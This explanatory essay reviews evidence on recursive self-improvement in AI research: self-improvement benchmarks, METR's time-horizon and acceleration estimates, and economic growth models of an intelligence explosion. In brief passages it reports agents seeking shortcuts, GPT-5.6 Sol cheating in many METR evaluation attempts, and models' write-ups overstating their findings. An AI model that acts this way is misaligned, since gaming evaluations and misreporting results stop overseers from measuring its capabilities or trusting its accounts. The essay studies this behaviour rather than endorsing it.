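Over 135 attempts each, GPT-6.2 Astra closed an average of 29.7% of the headroom and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%. If attempts at the same task typically vary by about 20 points, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the 4.8-point rise from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

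On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. This could be a serious weakness, since pre-training is usually the most expensive part of building a model, but the scoring may exaggerate it. Researchers usually measure pre-training by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and RSI Bench treats zero loss as the best possible score on some tasks. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable. On those tasks, an agent that cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.81 would score only about 6%, though many researchers would be pleased with that result.

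Scale kept only tasks that were still hard for frontier models and that separated stronger models from weaker ones, which lowers the average score and widens the gaps between models. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. They trace many of the failures to agent behaviors such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts.

OpenAI has its own index of self-improvement skills. *GPT-5.6*, its July 2026 announcement, compares three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with the earlier GPT-5.5.

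| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P (writing fast chip programs) | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT (training a small language model) | 2.7% | 1.7% | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite (post-training another model) | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Overall index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

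Sol beat GPT-5.5 on every test and by 16.2 points overall. Terra, which costs half as much as Sol, came within 2 points of Sol and beat it on the two tests that involve training a model. A stronger model is therefore not always better at improving models.

The overall index is hard to interpret. Luna has a slightly higher index than GPT-5.5, even though it trails on three of the four tests and leads by less than a point on the fourth. The index must therefore include other tests or rescale these four. OpenAI also designed the suite and ran it only on its own models. OpenAI doesn't treat the scores as evidence that the models can run AI research alone. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

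### Inventing a method

AI research involves inventing new methods as well as improving existing programs and training runs. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method as good as one that people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. It gives a model a research problem that human researchers have made progress on in a paper published too late for the model to have seen. The first such paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

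GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Epoch AI's full report (Owen, 2026) describes two newer models that did better, but they already had information about the human method and still didn't fully match it.

This makes it hard to compare model generations, since a newer model may do better because it is better at inventing methods or because its training data included the answer. Epoch AI could test each generation on a more recent paper, but one paper's method may be much harder to discover than another's. To separate skill from difficulty, it would need to use many papers or test old and new models on a paper that is in neither's training data.

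Because the test has only one human method to match, it is weak evidence of how often models could invent something useful in general. Still, the Sol model scored 15% on it, compared with above 50% on OpenAI's post-training test, one of the set tasks. The two scales are not comparable, but the results are consistent with the failures on RSI Bench, where agents often had trouble choosing which ideas to test.

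### Longer tasks and faster progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a broader trend in how long a task models can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers a program can check.

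Time horizons of this length are difficult to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated in so many attempts that discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider it reliable. METR still judged, based partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

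The time horizons also mostly measure performance on tasks with clear answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models improved on tasks that are harder to score, but remained weaker on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

A rising horizon shows that models are becoming more capable, but not how much AI contributed, because companies have also been spending more on chips, data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question using access to the company's internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as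 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI assistance probably caused most of the speedup.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI assistance alone would have raised the old pace by a little over 50%. At the ends of METR's range, the figure would be 15% or 100%. AI would be helping to build its successors in every case, but a 15% boost is a modest productivity gain, while a 100% boost would mean that AI added as much to the pace as everything else had contributed before.

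Outsiders can't narrow this range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but it warns that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain. There is also no comparable company that did the same research without AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes part of the speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example when reinforcement learning opened up a new source of gains.

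Heavy use of AI in research doesn't prove that newer models are better at improving models. OpenAI's researchers generated more than twice as many output tokens a day while testing GPT-5.6 as they ever had with GPT-5.5, and the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold over six months. OpenAI notes that such figures don't measure research progress.

### What separates research skill from a measured loop

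RSI Bench is in effect half of a swap test. It gives older and newer models the same starting point and budget, and the newer ones produce better results. This is good evidence that model development now produces models that are better at improving other models. It doesn't show that the older models caused this gain, because GPT-6.2 Astra was built by OpenAI's staff using the company's computing budget and an unknown amount of help from earlier models.

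The other half of the test would measure whether the improved models are better at improving models. When an agent finishes a task on RSI Bench, Scale scores what it produced and the process ends. The benchmark's tasks also fit within 12 chip-hours, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run uses, and a training recipe that helps a small model may not help a large one. Researchers could instead have an old and a new model each train a copy of the same open model, and then compare how well the two copies improve models. MASS has come closest to this, but it used a 27B model, two cycles and mostly familiar tasks.

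RSI Bench and OpenAI's suite also leave out some of the work of AI research, because people chose the problem, built the starting version and wrote the test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of this kind cover only narrow tasks with checkable results, while real AI research involves much more. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results.

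The missing work includes deciding which of thousands of changes to keep, and checking whether a change that improved one measure made the model worse in other ways. For now, this depends on tests designed by people, and the useless evaluations in METR's exercise suggest that models can't yet design these tests themselves.

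## Whether the evidence shows a feedback loop that will grow

The view that today's self-improving agents are early feedback loops that will grow depends on three claims:

1. Better models make stronger loops.
2. Loops help to produce better models.
3. Improvements don't get harder to find faster than models get better at finding them.

The argument for a growing feedback loop needs all three conditions to hold. If loops don't help produce the next model, each new model may bring a larger one-off gain, but the growth comes from whatever produced the model. If loops do help but improvements get harder too quickly, AI speeds up research for a while and then the speedup fades.

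The evidence that better models make stronger loops is mixed. STOP raised scores with GPT-4 and lowered them with GPT-3.5. Stronger editor models gained much more than weaker ones from a bare scaffold, but hardly more when writing skills. Strong solver models gained the most mainly on tasks where they had room to improve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a supporting result from Xue and Yang, in which letting a model design its own improvement process as it ran worked better than more structured methods for a strong model, but worse for a medium one.

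A scaffold loop with frozen weights can't show whether loops help produce better models, because the model never changes. The closest evidence comes from MASS, where training a model on its own teamwork made it a better editor, and from AI companies, which now use their models for part of the work of building new ones. A scaffold loop could contribute to that work indirectly, for example if a developer used AIDE²'s improved research agent to help train a model. No one appears to have measured how much this would help.

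Scaffold loops also provide little evidence about whether improvements get harder too quickly for the feedback loop to grow. Gains usually shrink within a run, as they did in MetaRSI even when the system updated its improver. But the base model doesn't improve during these runs, so they can't show what would happen if it did. Researchers have borrowed a model from economics to study the full loop.

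### A growth model for research that improves itself

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research effort turns into technological progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let S be the quality of AI software, such as how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort. Then

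growth rate of S = c × S^(−β) × R^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 52%, since some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 29% if effort stays the same.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting this into the equation gives

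growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 7% each time S doubles, because 2^0.1 ≈ 1.07. With the same λ and β = 0.8, it falls by about 13%, because 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87. After ten doublings, the growth rate is twice its starting value with β = 0.5 and a quarter of it with β = 0.8. Software keeps improving in both cases, but with β = 0.8 each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

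The assumption that R rises in proportion to S is reasonable for efficiency but less so for ability, since a model that scores twice as high on some test may not do twice as much research. If each doubling of S instead multiplies research effort by 2^a, the growth rate varies as S^(aλ − β), and progress speeds up only if a is greater than β/λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a must be above 0.83. The claim that better models make stronger loops amounts to saying that a is positive, which is not enough to show that growth will accelerate.

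### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If research is fully automated and R is proportional to S, progress speeds up when r is above 1.

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converts that improvement into an equivalent increase in computing time. Epoch AI measures effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, and estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

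Data on AI itself are much poorer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers as a measure of effort and compared it with an average rate of software progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead compared growth in staff at leading AI companies with growth in efficiency, based mainly on how much computing it takes to run models at a fixed level of performance.

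| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.32 | |
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The central estimates for AI are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. That estimate uses a count of language papers, which misses the effort behind important ideas borrowed from computer vision, such as a network design called residual connections. Ho and Whitfill think that counting outside research would probably raise their estimates, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. The estimates could also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same period and some of the progress credited to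 better software may have depended on larger training runs.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast progress could accelerate if these estimates held. It averages Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of S then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

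The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas most versions of the model cap λ at 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be about 0.72, and a tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds with this change, but it requires full automation, an r well above 1 and no other bottleneck.

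### Efficiency and ability

A model that measures software quality with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match one of the field's best researchers. The alternative model separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing).

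Progress accelerates in the long run only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, and their work limits progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of automated labor doesn't grow.

For efficiency, the returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. If a model's horizon doubles, it can do some tasks that were previously too long, so the share left to people shrinks. The estimate is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

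When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That figure depends on the chosen ranges and on a model that leaves out several bottlenecks, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which is the more useful result.

A scaffold loop can improve both an agent's capability and its efficiency. A new search tool may let an agent do tasks it couldn't do before, while AIDE²'s shorter prompts let it do more work for the same money. Measuring only whether an agent solves more tasks would miss some of the efficiency gains, which matter most in Tadepalli's model.

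### Compute as a bottleneck

AI research also needs experiments, which run on chips. A company could have a million automated researchers and still not have enough computing power to test their ideas.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending at OpenAI goes to computing and one third to people. If extra labor can partly make up for a shortage of computing, a standard economic formula changes the condition for acceleration to

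(1 − 2/3) × λ/β > 1

so r would have to be above 3. All of their central estimates fall below 1 after this adjustment. The estimate for language models, for example, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor can replace computing, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). They looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for a fixed amount of computing, but if it is below 1, the fixed computing eventually holds back progress however much labor a company adds.

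Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same 27 data points, depending on how they measured computing. σ was 2.58 when they used the total amount of computing and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

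The data don't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption largely fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

Chan and colleagues reply that automated researchers could find ways around a shortage of computing, for example by predicting large-scale results from small experiments or working on ideas that need fewer experiments. Cheaper training alone may not help. Whitfill and Wu point out that it reduces the cost of experiments and full-size training runs in the same proportion, so a company that spends the savings on larger models can run no more near-full-size experiments than before. Better predictions from small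 experiments would help, but they would have to keep improving. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the objection directly by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### The time each cycle takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies another limit, the time each cycle of the loop takes. In the growth model with r above 1, S reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if each cycle takes a fixed amount of time, however large the improvements are. The cycle time has to shrink toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if it doesn't.

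No one expects S to reach infinity, but training time could limit its growth much earlier. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, while training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, each generation would have to improve S more than fiftyfold, or nearly six doublings at once, to keep up that pace.

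Developers can also improve a model after its main training, which is faster than training a new one, and they can change a scaffold faster still. AIDE² produced a rewrite about every two hours. Scaffold loops could therefore keep improving an agent while the next model is in training. But if each model limits what its scaffold can achieve, these gains will eventually stop until the next model arrives.

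### The case for growth

Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward AI that automates its own development. They left retraining base models to later work, so they argue that an open-ended search can keep finding useful changes and that better coding agents will be better at changing themselves. Their control run partly supports this, because freezing the editor lowered the final score. Jeff Clune, who helped create the system, also co-authored Chan's paper, which extends the argument to all of AI research.

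Srikanth and colleagues argue that ordinary research has diminishing returns because the problems get harder while the research process stays about as efficient. A loop that improves the process itself could offset this. AIDE² did produce a more efficient research agent, which supports part of the argument. But Srikanth and colleagues also say that returns will accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at driving the loop than the agent that discovered it, and their test of this was inconclusive. They add that automating the search shifts part of the bottleneck from engineers to computing, which makes the supply of computing more important.

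Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses historical data to argue more generally that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Tadepalli reports that its estimates of r range from 1 to 4.

The most confident forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a probability below 4%.

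In the growth model with λ = 0.6, a speedup of 1.7 requires about 2.4 times as much effective research effort. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They get dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 by extending recent trends in research skill, automation and staff productivity. Their full model also includes the effect of automation on later progress. It gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that reach a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. The median moves later if they also require a speedup of 1.2 in May, because many of the simulations this excludes had reached 1.7 by growing faster.

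If METR is right, this is good evidence that AI already helps to produce better models, which no scaffold experiment could show. It is weaker evidence that the process will keep accelerating, because a large speedup at one time doesn't show how quickly improvements are getting harder to find, and forecasts that extend recent trends assume they will continue. METR's estimate of the overall speedup is also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3.

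### The ceiling on a frozen model

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the clearest explanation of why a scaffold loop should level off. They assume, but don't prove, that a frozen model limits what any scaffold it builds can achieve. If that is true, the gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

Their hypothesis is about the agent's gains before it reaches the limit. A fixed scaffold gives the model a fixed set of possible improvements, and the gains shrink as the loop uses up those improvements. A scaffold that the model can rewrite may make new improvements possible. For example, an agent that writes a script to test one part of a program in isolation can then check changes that it couldn't check before. With a frozen model, the agent would still level off eventually, but its gains might grow for a while first.

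A proposed test of this hypothesis would give one frozen model a series of increasingly capable scaffolds. The simplest has no tools, and later ones let the agent run tests, search code, and eventually write and keep its own tools. The experiment would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If better scaffolds don't raise that share, they only help the model solve the same tasks in fewer attempts, and the hypothesis fails.

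The existing evidence is consistent with a ceiling on self-improvement but doesn't establish one. In an experiment where Claude models repeatedly revised their own solutions to coding tasks, the average gain per round fell from 15.6 points to 2.9 with Sonnet and from 9.7 to 3.3 with the weaker Haiku. Sonnet gained more in total. But the loop stopped working on a task once it was solved, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks left. In real software projects, the amount of code changed also fell during a session, but it fell in much the same way for programmers working before AI tools existed.

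Supporters of the growth argument can reply that models don't stay frozen for long. Each new model may have a higher ceiling, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues agree that retraining can raise it. This answers the objection only if the loops help produce the new model. If nearly all of the improvement comes from people's work and larger training runs, the loops have little to do with the higher ceiling.

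### Doubts about acceleration

In a September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues find that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. They conclude that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The main constraints they name are the quality of feedback, interactions between changes, and independent testing.

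Chan and colleagues partly agree. They write that productivity gains from automating AI research haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching that level. They argue that policymakers should prepare now because an explosion could leave little time to act.

Another objection is that getting better at tasks whose answers a program can check doesn't necessarily make a model better at choosing a research question or recognizing that an approach has failed. Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on such tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research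 seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues reply that AI research is unusually easy to check. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model improves. Much of the work can be checked this way, which may be enough to speed up progress considerably. It is unclear how much the remaining work would hold progress back. In the growth model, a task that AI can't do becomes more of a bottleneck as everything else gets faster, so poor judgment about what to try could matter more later than now.

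Supporters expect models to take over these tasks too. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation leads to an explosion even while people still do some tasks. That work covers progress in both hardware and software. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no one has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

### Why a threshold doesn't establish a trend

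STOP's switch from losses to gains doesn't show how much a still better model would help. Suppose a loop loses 5 points with one model and gains 10 with the next. With a third model that is better by the same amount, the loop might gain 25 points if the trend is a straight line, 10 if the benefit has leveled off, or 3 if the model no longer needs most of what the loop adds. The first two results fit all three outcomes.

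To use the growth model, researchers need to know how many times larger the contribution to research becomes each time the language model's quality doubles. A change from −5 to 10 doesn't provide that number, because multiplying a loss by a positive number can't produce a gain. Researchers would need results from several models that all benefit from the loop, on tasks that leave each of them room to improve. They would also have to show that a gain on those tasks means a similar gain in useful research.

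Small gains today don't rule out larger ones later. Suppose AI does some share of research tasks instantly, people do the rest, and all the tasks are necessary. If people can move freely to the remaining tasks, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − share).

| Share of tasks AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the automated share of research from 0% to 20% has little effect, but raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed of research by ten. These figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited AI labor and instantaneous experiments. But they show why a modest effect now is compatible with a very large one after further automation. It is equally compatible with automation stalling at 50%, which would make research at most twice as fast as with no automation.

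Even under full automation, acceleration could be hard to detect at first. With λ = 0.6, three doublings of S would raise the growth rate by 23% if β is 0.5 and lower it by 34% if β is 0.8. Three doublings would take roughly a year at one every 4.5 months. The growth rates in the two cases would then differ by a factor of about 1.9, which is less than the difference between the two ends of METR's range for Anthropic.
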